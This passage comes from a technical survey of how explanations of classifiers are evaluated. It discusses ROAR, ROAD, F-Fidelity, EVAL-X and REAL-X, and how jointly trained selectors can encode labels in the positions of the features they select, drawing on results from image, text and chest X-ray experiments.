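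They fix this by training the predictor to answer 50–50 whenever it is given the attacker's selections. After this training, the attacks succeeded about half the time, no better than chance. The table shows the effect on Lei and colleagues' design with roughly 10% of the words selected. F1 measures the overlap with rationales marked by people.

| Reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
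|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 79.7% | 82.8% | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer aroma | 82.9% | 86.3% | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 84.7% | 86.6% | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 97.5% | 97.5% | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 97.5% | 97.0% | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 96.0% | 96.5% | 31.6 | 36.4 |

For hotel service, the rationales improved considerably while accuracy fell slightly, so choosing by accuracy would have favored the model with worse rationales. The beer scores are better than they look, because a selector limited to 10% of the words could reach an F1 of at most about 70 on appearance, where people marked about 18.5% as relevant. Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with only one random seed, which makes the smaller gains uncertain, but F1 rose in every comparison with the original design.

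Larger language models don't necessarily help. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, with a much simpler network in Lei and colleagues' design. On beer aroma, rationale F1 was 32.0 with BERT and 41.8 with the simpler network. They attribute BERT's lower score to the way it mixes information from the whole text into its representation of each word, which makes relevant and irrelevant words harder to tell apart.

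Yuan and colleagues also counted correct predictions whose rationales contained at most 20% of the words people had marked and were at least half punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of". With BERT, these made up 12.4% of the test reviews. Lowering the one-half threshold to 30% raised the figure to 47.7%, but many meaningful phrases would also meet that lower threshold.

Codes based on position also occur in practice. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports degeneration in most cases, which tended to depend on position and often involved the first sentence. The paper divides each document into tenths and rejects versions of the model whose rationales for different labels differ by more than 20% in any tenth. This catches the first-word and last-word code, but a punctuation code could pass if its marks came from the same parts of the text for each label.

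Liu, Deng and colleagues take another approach in *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025). They reward the selector for choosing words that produce a large response in the final layer of the predictor's network, rather than for accurate predictions. On film reviews, their method's rationale F1 was 37.4, compared with 24.1 for Lei and colleagues' design, though they took the 24.1 figure from an earlier paper.

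Even so, some recent work treats good predictions as evidence that the selected features matter. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes restricting the classifier to the rationale as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification". *TEFM* (2026), a method for structured data, looks for the smallest set of features that preserves a model's predictions, on the grounds that this forces it to choose features that "genuinely contribute to the decision". A selector could meet that requirement with a single feature by showing a period for one class and a comma for the other.

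## Image pixels removed and the model retrained in the ROAR test

FRESH trains a new classifier on text that an extractor has already selected. Two years earlier, Hooker and colleagues used the same kind of retraining to compare explanations of image classifiers. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much accuracy a retrained model loses. A second version, keep-and-retrain, keeps those pixels and deletes the rest, so it measures post-hoc accuracy with a newly trained model as the evaluator instead of the original model.

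### From a ranking of pixels to a new model

Both versions score attribution methods, which give every pixel a number for its importance. Ranking the pixels and choosing a cutoff turns an attribution method into a selector. The removal version has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
3. Replace the top share of each image's pixels, such as the top 90%, with one fixed color.
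4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If an explanation is good, replacing its highest-ranked pixels and retraining the model should greatly reduce accuracy. Keep-and-retrain replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so accuracy should stay high.

Hooker and colleagues ran the tests with the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs), Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds) and Food 101 (75,750 photographs of dishes). They started with three basic attribution methods. The first uses gradients, which measure how much a slight change in a pixel would change the model's output. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative signals while computing the gradients.

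The ROAR experiments also tested three ways of combining 15 estimates of pixel importance, each made from a noisy copy of the image. SmoothGrad averages the estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. The baselines were a random ranking of pixels and a filter that ranks edges highest. Neither uses the model, so any useful explanation should beat both.

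### What retraining corrects

The case for retraining the model after removing pixels is strong. When Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original model's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a model retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original model failed mostly because the altered images looked unfamiliar.

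Hooker and colleagues also generated artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested a ranking that put the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones remained.

Retraining therefore answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs. But as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained model is a different model from the one that produced the explanation. It also learns from the true labels, so its accuracy depends on what the altered images reveal about the label, which may include information the original model never used.

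### Worse than a random ranking

In the removal test, the three basic methods generally did worse than the random ranking, and SmoothGrad didn't help. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, accuracy was 63.5% for the random ranking and 68.2% for Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better, lowering accuracy to 11.1% and 10.4% when applied to gradients.

Hooker and colleagues put keep-and-retrain in an appendix because most methods scored similarly on it. The table compares accuracy on Birdsnap under keep-and-retrain and ROAR when only a tenth of the pixels remain. Accuracy with whole photographs was 66.7%.

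| Ranking | Highest-ranked 10% remain | Lowest-ranked 10% remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Edge filter | 44.8% | 44.3% |
| Gradients | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.6% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad on gradients | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 55.3% | 12.4% |

SmoothGrad is the best of these six rankings in the keep test and the worst in the removal test. The tenth of pixels it ranks highest and the tenth it ranks lowest each predict the species almost as well as the whole photograph, while a random tenth does much worse. Redundancy among pixels can't explain this alone, because it would help the random tenth too. The retrained model may be learning something from the pattern of deleted pixels.

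### Why the retrained model learns the mask

ROAR replaces deleted pixels with a fixed color, so the retrained model's training inputs reveal the mask, as they do for L2X's network. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the model's predictions therefore approach p(y | x_S, selector chose S) instead of p(y | x_S).

As with FRESH, this can happen without joint training, because the pixels an attribution method ranks highest may differ by class. Puli and colleagues later proved that an encoding explanation can get the best possible ROAR score.

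Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the mask's contribution from that of the visible pixels. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the information about the class that the retrained model can use. On the right, the first term is the information the visible pixels add once the mask is known, the second is the information in the mask alone, and the last is the information the mask would add if the altered image were already known. If the deleted pixels are recognizable, the altered image reveals the mask, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information about the class.

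More information nearly always allows higher accuracy. With two equally common classes, for example, half a bit of information lets the best possible classifier reach between 75% and 89% accuracy.

The mask's contribution can help or hurt an explanation's score, depending on the version of the test. Rong and colleagues imagine a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or right of the image. A sensible explanation marks the object. The removal test deletes the object but leaves a gap on the same side, so a retrained model can still classify every image correctly, which gives the explanation the worst possible score even though it marked the right pixels.

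In the keep test, a hypothetical explanation deletes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The retrained model can again be right every time, whatever the visible pixels contain, so this useless explanation gets the best possible score.

A mask that reveals the class raises accuracy in both tests. This inflates an explanation's score in the keep test, where high accuracy counts as success, and makes the explanation look worse in the removal test, where low accuracy counts as success. A random ranking has an advantage in the removal test because its masks reveal nothing about the class, which may partly explain why it beat the three basic methods.

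### How much the masks reveal

Rong and colleagues measured the information in real masks using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They computed masks with eight attribution methods and trained a classifier on the masks alone, with no pixel values. For SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a classifier trained on the full photographs and 10% for guessing.

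They also trained a small network to identify which pixels of an altered image had been replaced. It made almost no mistakes when the replacement color was fixed, so a retrained model could easily recover the mask. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already pointed out that the positions of missing pixels give ROAR's retrained model extra cues.

A mask can reveal the class through an object's shape, not only through an arbitrary code like a period for "positive". If an attribution method ranks a horse's pixels highest, the mask may have the outline of a horse. The keep test would still count information from the outline as coming from the visible pixels. However, the 80% figure doesn't show how much the retrained models relied on the masks, because the visible pixels may contain much of the same information.

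### Hiding the gaps

Rong and colleagues' method, noisy linear imputation, makes deleted pixels hard to detect by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbors. The four direct neighbors each get a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, the averages form a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little random noise so that a model can't identify the filled pixels by their exact averages.

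The new filling made the rankings of the eight methods much more consistent. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

| Rankings compared | Fixed color | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and removal tests, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Keep and removal tests, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, removal test | 0.15 | 0.84 |
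| With and without retraining, keep test | 0.09 | 0.94 |

In the classifier experiment, the masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients revealed the most. When the filling was a fixed color, this method ranked first in the keep test and last in the removal test among the four methods based on Integrated Gradients. We would expect this if its masks were raising accuracy in both tests. With the new filling, it ranked first in both.

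Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference to the rankings. They call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds to score one method on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is right. On Food 101, the new filling made the keep and removal rankings agree more when the model was retrained, but slightly less when it wasn't, and ROAD doesn't retrain. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that ROAD did no better than simple baselines on a wider range of models and datasets. Rong and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a generative network, which hid the mask better but could add details that were never in the photograph, such as new patterns on a dog's body.

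Deleting the same features from every input also stops the leak, because the mask then carries no information about any individual's label. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this with income and credit card data, averaging the importance scores over all training examples and applying ROAR to the resulting ranking. But this evaluates only the overall ranking, not the explanation given for each person.

### Negative scores

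In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) propose a different reason for ROAR's odd results. An attribution method can give a pixel a negative score if it counts as evidence for another class. ROAR deletes pixels from the highest score down, so the most negative pixels, which often belong to the object, remain until the end. In one of their examples, the negative pixels left over from a handwritten 7 form a 1.

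This fits the Birdsnap results. SmoothGrad's lowest-ranked pixels have strongly negative scores and may well be informative. SmoothGrad-Squared has no negative scores, so its lowest-ranked pixels are the ones that barely affect the output. Retraining on those pixels gave only 12.4% accuracy.

Cai and colleagues also prove that such pixels can become more informative after deletion. Suppose a stroke appears in 40 images of class A, 60 of class B and no others. In the original data, an image with the stroke has a 40% chance of belonging to A. If the attribution method treats the stroke as evidence for B, ROAR deletes it from the 60 images of B and leaves it in the 40 of A, so any image that still shows the stroke must belong to A.

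Cai and colleagues attribute this gain to a shift in the data. The shift arises because the decision to show the stroke depends on the class, so it is also a case of encoding. Their explanation therefore overlaps with that of Rong and colleagues.

They recommend keep-and-retrain to avoid the problem, but this only reverses the direction of the error. The stroke would now remain in images of B and disappear from images of A, so the probability of B given the stroke would rise from 60% to 100%, and the explanation would get credit for the extra accuracy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, keeping the top 10% of pixels according to Integrated Gradients gave 99.0% accuracy, almost the same as whole images, while keeping a random 10% gave 78.6%. Cai and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the method finds influential pixels. It may well find them, but masks that reveal the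 digit could produce the same result.

They also propose a version that retrains only the model's final layer, which takes less compute and stays closer to the model being explained. On CIFAR-10, the top 10% of pixels from Integrated Gradients gave 31.6% accuracy this way and 83.9% with full retraining. The frozen layers may work poorly on images with deleted pixels, or full retraining may let the model learn more from the masks, but these figures aren't enough to tell which.

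### Blurred maps

A removal score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model or the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compares two random ways of deleting half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% with scattered pixels deleted and 28.2% with one solid rectangle deleted. The rectangle lowers accuracy more because it can hide a whole part of the bird, while scattered gaps leave similar pixels nearby.

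Song and colleagues then blurred the importance maps of several attribution methods, which makes the deleted areas more solid. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet one standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' success may come from the shape of the areas they delete.

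Researchers still use ROAR as evidence of an attribution method's quality. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a method that lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30% with half of the pixels removed, a larger drop than with any competing method. Information in the masks can't explain this result, because it would have raised accuracy, but masks that removed pixels in more solid blocks could explain it.

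### The cost of retraining

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still counts ROAR and keep-and-retrain among the more defensible tests because they control for unfamiliar inputs. It also notes that the computation required has limited them to small experiments. Each combination of method and deletion level requires a new model, usually several, because results vary between training runs. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, 2,700 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods on CIFAR-10 and left out ImageNet because it would have taken too long.

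Cai and colleagues point out that, besides the training runs, ROAR requires an explanation for every training image, while a test without retraining needs explanations only for the test images. Their final-layer version is about 100 times faster than full keep-and-retrain when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes.

In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) object to retraining because it takes a lot of computation and can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the positions of the deleted features. They recommend a single evaluator trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X.

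### F-Fidelity and masks that ignore the explanation

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the original model once, on images with randomly deleted pixels, and uses that copy to score every attribution method. This keeps the model from learning any one method's masks. To score an explanation, it deletes a random portion of the top-ranked pixels, but never more of the image than was deleted during fine-tuning, to guard against unfamiliar inputs.

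The F-Fidelity paper tests its metric by adding increasing amounts of random noise to explanations from a good attribution method. The versions with less noise should be better, so the correct order is known in advance. The table shows how well three removal tests recovered this order for Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of an image. A score of −1 means the test found the correct order, and 1 means it found the reverse.

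| Removal test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retraining | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the original model got the order almost right, while ROAR got it mostly backwards. Masks that reveal the class would have this effect, because adding noise makes them less revealing and so lowers the retrained model's accuracy, which improves the ROAR score. Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to this leakage and to possible problems in training. Leakage can't fully explain the results on CIFAR-100, where the original model also got the order largely backwards without any retraining.

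In the keep version, all three tests recovered the correct order on both datasets. This is only weak evidence for keep-and-retrain, because noise degrades both the choice of pixels and the information in the mask, so a test that responded only to the mask would produce the same order. Zheng and colleagues also didn't include an explanation designed to encode the class, so their experiments don't show directly how F-Fidelity would score one.

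## One pixel that identifies a digit, EVAL-X and REAL-X

F-Fidelity scores explanations with a model trained only on random deletions. Three years earlier, Jethani and colleagues used the same idea to deal with a more extreme failure. They trained L2X on MNIST and allowed its selector to show its predictor only one pixel of each handwritten digit. The predictor still identified 96.0% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole images.

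The position of one pixel can distinguish ten digits this well, though its brightness can't. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a selector that shows one pixel has 784 masks to choose from. It needs only ten of them to encode the digit, such as one pixel for every 0, the pixel next to it for every 1, and so on. The selector has the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and show the pixel that stands for its answer. The predictor only has to learn which position goes with which digit.

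Puli and colleagues describe the selected pixel as a black background pixel, which contains no part of the digit. L2X hides a pixel by multiplying its value by zero, so if black is also stored as zero, the predictor receives zero for both selected black pixels and hidden ones. A code made of black pixels therefore works only if black is stored as some other value. Otherwise, the code must use pixels that contain ink.

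### What joint training rewards

INVASE, the method by Yoon and colleagues, can have the same problem. Its selector gives each feature a probability of being shown, then makes a separate random choice for each. The number of selected features can therefore vary between inputs, whereas L2X fixes it in advance.

INVASE has three networks: a selector, a predictor and a baseline that predicts the label from the full input. A mask can score badly because it hides something important or because the input is hard to classify. Subtracting the baseline's score removes much of the second effect, which makes training steadier without changing which selector and predictor are best.

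Jethani and colleagues show that L2X and INVASE pursue essentially the same goal. Both train a selector and predictor together to maximize

average of [log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)].

Here s is the mask that the selector draws for input x, m(x, s) is the masked input, and q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. R is a penalty that grows with the number of features shown, and λ sets its weight. L2X has no penalty term and instead fixes the number of features shown.

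The first term is the jointly trained predictor's log-likelihood score, which a code can raise as much as informative values can. If the code uses fewer features than an explanation that selects informative features, its penalty is also smaller.

### Why one feature is enough

Jethani and colleagues' first lemma states when the best solution must be this small. It has three conditions:

1. The input completely determines the label.
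2. There are no more possible labels than features.
3. The penalty increases with every additional feature.

Under these conditions, a selector and predictor that maximize the joint objective never show more than one feature of any input.

To see why, suppose a solution shows two or more features for some inputs. There are at least as many features as labels, so we can assign each label a different feature. Wherever the solution shows any features, we replace them with the one assigned to the correct label, and we leave it unchanged where it shows nothing. The selector can do this because it can work out the correct label from the full input. The predictor can now give the correct label a probability of 1 wherever a feature is shown, so the first term is at least as high as before. The penalty is lower, so the original solution wasn't the best one.

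The lemma allows the single selected feature to be relevant. If one blood test always determined a diagnosis, a selector could satisfy the lemma by choosing only that test, without encoding the diagnosis in its choice. But no single pixel value determines a handwritten digit, so a solution that reaches perfect accuracy on MNIST with one pixel must encode the digit in its choice of pixel.

The lemma, like Ellinson and colleagues' result about L2X, describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. It also applies to L2X only indirectly, because L2X has no penalty. Jethani and colleagues note that L2X encodes when the user limits it to the smallest number of features that still allows the best predictions. They also prove that the joint objective favors leaving out switch features.

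In most real data, the input leaves some doubt about the label. A good predictor must then give the right probabilities, and a code needs a separate mask for each set of probabilities. Jethani and colleagues' extension of the lemma counts the masks available. With D features, the number of masks that show at most j of them is

1 + D + D(D − 1)/2 + …,

continuing up to the term for masks that show exactly j. The selector can encode N different sets of probabilities once this sum reaches N.

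For example, expressing the probability of pneumonia to the nearest percentage point takes 101 masks, one for each value from 0% to 100%. A patient record with 14 features has 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 masks that show at most two features, so two are enough, whatever they measure. An image with 784 pixels has 307,721 masks that show at most two pixels and about 80 million that show at most three.

A selector with this many masks can nearly eliminate the loss of log-likelihood from the two-mask height and hair color code. However, the extension proves only that such codes exist. A second feature increases the penalty, and the gain in log-likelihood may not offset this increase.

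### An evaluator trained on coin flips

EVAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' method for scoring explanations with a predictor that no selector has influenced. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs with their labels. Flip a fair coin for every feature of every input, and replace the feature with a placeholder if the coin comes up tails.
2. Adjust the network so that it gives the correct labels a higher probability. Repeat with new batches and new coin flips.
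3. After training, give the network the masked test inputs produced by a selector, and compute its accuracy or log-likelihood score.

In symbols, the training maximizes the average of log q(y | m(x, r)), where r is the mask produced by the coin flips.

Jethani's *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X* gives the example of a selector that shows a pixel on the left for a dog and one on the right for a cat. If the masks are chosen by coin flips instead, any given pixel is visible in about half of the pictures of each animal. Whether a pixel is visible is then unrelated to the animal, so the network can learn only from the pixel's value.

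More formally, the coin flips are independent of both the input and the label, so for any subset R,

p(y | x_R = a, coin flips chose R) = p(y | x_R = a).

This is the equality that fails when a selector chooses the features, and its failure is what undermined L2X's lower bound.

It also determines what EVAL-X learns at its optimum. With D features there are 2^D possible masks, all equally likely, so the training objective is an average of 2^D log-likelihoods, one for each subset R. Each is highest when the predictions equal p(y | x_R). Because the placeholders show which subset the network has received, a flexible enough network can match all of these distributions at once. An ideal EVAL-X would therefore give, for any explanation, p(y | x_S), the left side of the formal goal of per-input selection.

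Training with placeholders also answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs, at least in part.

When this kind of training uses another model's predictions as labels, Covert and colleagues describe it as fitting a substitute for that model that can make predictions from incomplete inputs. The substitute could replace the original model in a post-hoc accuracy test, but the explanation would then be scored using a different network from the one it is meant to explain.

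### REAL-X and a control for it

REAL-X uses the same kind of predictor to train a selector. Each training step updates the two separately. The predictor is trained on randomly masked inputs, as in EVAL-X. The selector's objective is still the predictor's log-likelihood minus a penalty for each feature shown. The crucial change is that the predictor is never trained on the selector's masks.

This breaks the feedback loop behind the punctuation code in reviews. REAL-X would train its predictor with periods shown at random in both positive and negative reviews, so the selector would gain nothing by showing a period unless the period itself is informative. The predictor can also be fully trained before the selector, and Jethani and colleagues found that this worked about equally well on simulated data.

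REAL-X also differs from L2X and INVASE in the technique it uses to train a selector that makes all-or-nothing choices, so any better results could come from that technique instead of the random masks. To control for this, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's training technique and penalty but trains its predictor jointly with the selector.

Another possible remedy is to hide the mask from the predictor. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) shows that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X can all be written as versions of one statistical model, which allows a part-by-part comparison. It identifies a common weakness in how they treat hidden features, which all three replace with zeros, although REAL-X's predictor is trained on inputs with random features zeroed out. Senetaire and colleagues instead fill each gap with several random draws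 of plausible values and average the resulting predictions. Without a placeholder marking the hidden features, it is harder for the predictor to use the mask as a code. They report more plausible selections as a result, but the method needs a second model that can generate realistic values.

### Scores on handwritten digits

Jethani and colleagues trained the four methods on 60,000 MNIST images and tested them on 10,000. For each method, the table compares the accuracy of the method's own predictor with that of EVAL-X on the same selections.

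| Method | How its own predictor trains | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | With the selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | With the selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | With the selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | On random masks | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X has the highest accuracy with its own predictor, 96.0%, and the lowest with EVAL-X, 11.4%. A model that always answered "1" would also score 11.4%, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are 1s. EVAL-X could therefore extract almost no information about the digit from the same pixels L2X's predictor used.

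The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative, because the two methods differ mainly in how they train the predictor. Their accuracy with their own predictors differs by only one point, but REAL-X scores nearly 30 points higher under EVAL-X. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, which suggests that its predictor had learned to associate an almost empty image with those digits. REAL-X selected pixels along the strokes or in areas that help to distinguish one digit from another.

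Part of the gap may come from the rule for choosing each method's setting, which was to take the fewest pixels that kept the method's own accuracy within 5% of the full-image network's. This rule favors the version of a joint method that relies most on a code, because a code keeps accuracy high when almost every pixel is hidden. L2X was tested with up to 200 pixels, and the rule selected the version with one. A version with more pixels might have scored much better on EVAL-X. REAL-X also had a penalty weight of 5, compared with 10 for BASE-X, so it may have shown more pixels, which would help its EVAL-X score.

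REAL-X also has an advantage on this test. Its selector was trained against a predictor with the same objective as EVAL-X, so we would expect its selections to suit EVAL-X better than other methods' selections. Even so, REAL-X's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 86.7% when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor. If both networks had reached their optimum, they would have given the same predictions. The seven-point drop suggests that the selector had partly adapted to errors specific to its own predictor.

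### Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health. The set included all 2,776 of the collection's images labeled with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and the rest were labeled "normal". Doctors can diagnose cardiomegaly by comparing the greatest width of the heart with that of the chest cavity and examining the heart's outline. A sensible explanation should therefore show the edges of the heart and chest.

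The selectors chose blocks of pixels instead of single pixels. Jethani and colleagues used 5,000 images for training, 300 for choosing settings and 300 for testing. The table gives the test results, including AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen cardiomegaly image as more likely to show the condition than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

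| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X | AUROC, own predictor | AUROC, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.848 | 0.581 |
| INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% | 0.819 | 0.548 |
| BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% | 0.818 | 0.595 |
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% | 0.838 | 0.777 |

A network given whole X-rays was 78.0% accurate. When evaluated with their own predictors, the four methods performed almost equally well, and L2X had the highest AUROC. When evaluated with EVAL-X, the three joint methods did little better than guessing, as Jethani and colleagues expected if the methods' selections were encoding the diagnosis.

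With only 300 test images, each EVAL-X accuracy has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The ranking of the three joint methods is therefore unreliable, since L2X leads BASE-X by only seven images. REAL-X's lead of 16 points over L2X is much too large to be explained by the choice of test images, although a different training run might have given a different gap.

Jethani and colleagues asked two expert radiologists to compare the four methods' selections for 50 randomly chosen test X-rays, a check that didn't involve any predictor. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the selections in random order, judged which ones gave enough information to diagnose cardiomegaly, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4, with ties allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

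An average rank of 1.08 means that REAL-X came first, or tied for first, almost every time. This supports the EVAL-X result, and it can't be explained by REAL-X's selector having trained against a similar predictor. But radiologists would probably also prefer an explanation that showed more of the heart, and L2X could show at most ten blocks. Their ranking measures whether a selection contains what a doctor would look for, but it doesn't test whether the choice of blocks also encodes the selector's answer, because a selector could show the whole outline of the heart and signal its answer with one extra block.

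Experts can check explanations this way only when they already know what to look for. Jethani describes working on a model that used an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate how well the heart pumps blood. Jethani had been told that physicians couldn't make this estimate from the recording alone, and so couldn't tell whether an explanation was reasonable. In such cases a score like EVAL-X may be the only evidence available, so the quality of the evaluator matters more.

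### When the evaluator is poor

The proof that EVAL-X learns p(y | x_R) assumes a network that makes the best possible prediction from every subset of features. This is far from realistic for images, because an MNIST image has 2^784 possible masks and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

The masks EVAL-X sees in training are also unlike the ones it later scores. Showing each of 784 pixels with probability one half leaves 392 visible on average, and nearly always between 340 and 440. The chance of a mask with exactly one visible pixel is about 1 in 10^233. When EVAL-X scored L2X, it therefore made predictions from images with far fewer visible pixels than any it had trained on, although it had trained with the same placeholders. Part of the original objection to scoring masked inputs with a model trained on whole images therefore still applies.

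A low EVAL-X score can therefore mean that the selected values contain little information, or that they contain plenty that the evaluator can't use. L2X's 11.4% could have either cause. The case against L2X is still strong without EVAL-X, because a background pixel obviously can't distinguish ten digits, but most explanations are harder to judge by inspection.

Jethani and colleagues tested the evaluator directly on three simulated datasets with 11 features each, few enough to train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. These models don't have to generalize across subsets, so they approximate the truth well. The table shows the AUROC for each method's selections on the dataset where EVAL-X did worst.

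| Method | EVAL-X | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.774 | 0.798 |
| BASE-X | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| L2X | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| INVASE | 0.740 | 0.767 |

EVAL-X gave a lower score than the separate models in all 12 comparisons across the three datasets. The shortfall was at most 0.005 on two datasets, but on the third it ranged from 0.011 for BASE-X to 0.027 for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the pattern among the methods stays the same, and REAL-X does come first throughout. But on the third dataset, L2X scores slightly higher than INVASE under EVAL-X and lower under the separate models. These small errors occurred under very favorable conditions. With 10,000 training examples and 2,048 masks, EVAL-X would be trained on each mask about five times in every pass through the data, whereas on MNIST it would almost never be trained on the same mask twice.

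INVASE's result on MNIST may be an example of a larger error. Its accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with EVAL-X. Encoding could produce such a drop, but Jethani and colleagues observe that INVASE seemed to train poorly and selected much the same pixels for every digit. If the masks had been identical, they couldn't have carried any information about the digit, and the whole 43-point gap would have come from the evaluator. The masks did vary somewhat, and a code for ten digits needs very little variation. Encoding may therefore still explain some of the gap, but the two accuracy figures aren't enough to determine how much.

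A fixed mask could help to settle such cases. We would choose one set of pixels, use it for every image, and train a specialist network on those pixels alone. Because the mask never changes, neither the specialist nor EVAL-X can use it to infer the label. If the specialist is 90% accurate and EVAL-X only 60%, the difference measures how much EVAL-X underperforms on that subset. This takes one extra model per subset, and testing a few subsets of the same size as the explanations would give some idea of how far to trust a low score.

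Results from Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest the weakness may be large. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, they compared REAL-X with a method that selects the same pixels in every image. REAL-X was considerably less accurate, even though it can choose different pixels for each image, which should be an advantage. They speculate that REAL-X overfit because of leakage and that the random masks used in its training also lowered its accuracy. The second explanation would apply equally to EVAL-X, which trains in the same way.

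One possible improvement is to draw the masks with a probability other than one half. The proof works for any random masks that are independent of the input and label, provided that every subset has some chance of appearing. An evaluator meant for explanations of about 20 pixels could therefore train mostly on subsets of about that size and still have the same optimum. It would train less on large subsets, but those matter less if no explanation uses them.

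A high score isn't conclusive, even with a good evaluator. Random masks keep EVAL-X from learning a code specific to one selector, but the selector can still use the whole input to pick features whose ordinary meaning points to its chosen answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* later exploited this on film reviews. Puli and colleagues proved that an encoding explanation can score higher on EVAL-X than a non-encoding one, and Oosterhuis and colleagues found leakage in REAL-X.

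## Simulated data with a switch feature

Nobody knows for certain which pixels of a photograph or X-ray an explanation should contain. Simulated data avoids this problem because the researcher writes the rule that produces the labels. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on three simulated datasets from a benchmark that the L2X and INVASE papers had used earlier. The datasets contain a switch feature that affects every label, but a selector and predictor that train together can leave it out of their explanations and predict just as well.

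### Two formulas and a sign

Each record has eleven independent features, x₁ to x₁₁, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U), where U comes from one of three formulas.

| Formula | U |
|---|---|
| A | x₁x₂ |
| B | x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4 |
| C | −10 sin(0.2x₇) + \|x₈\| + x₉ + e^(−x₁₀) − 2.4 |

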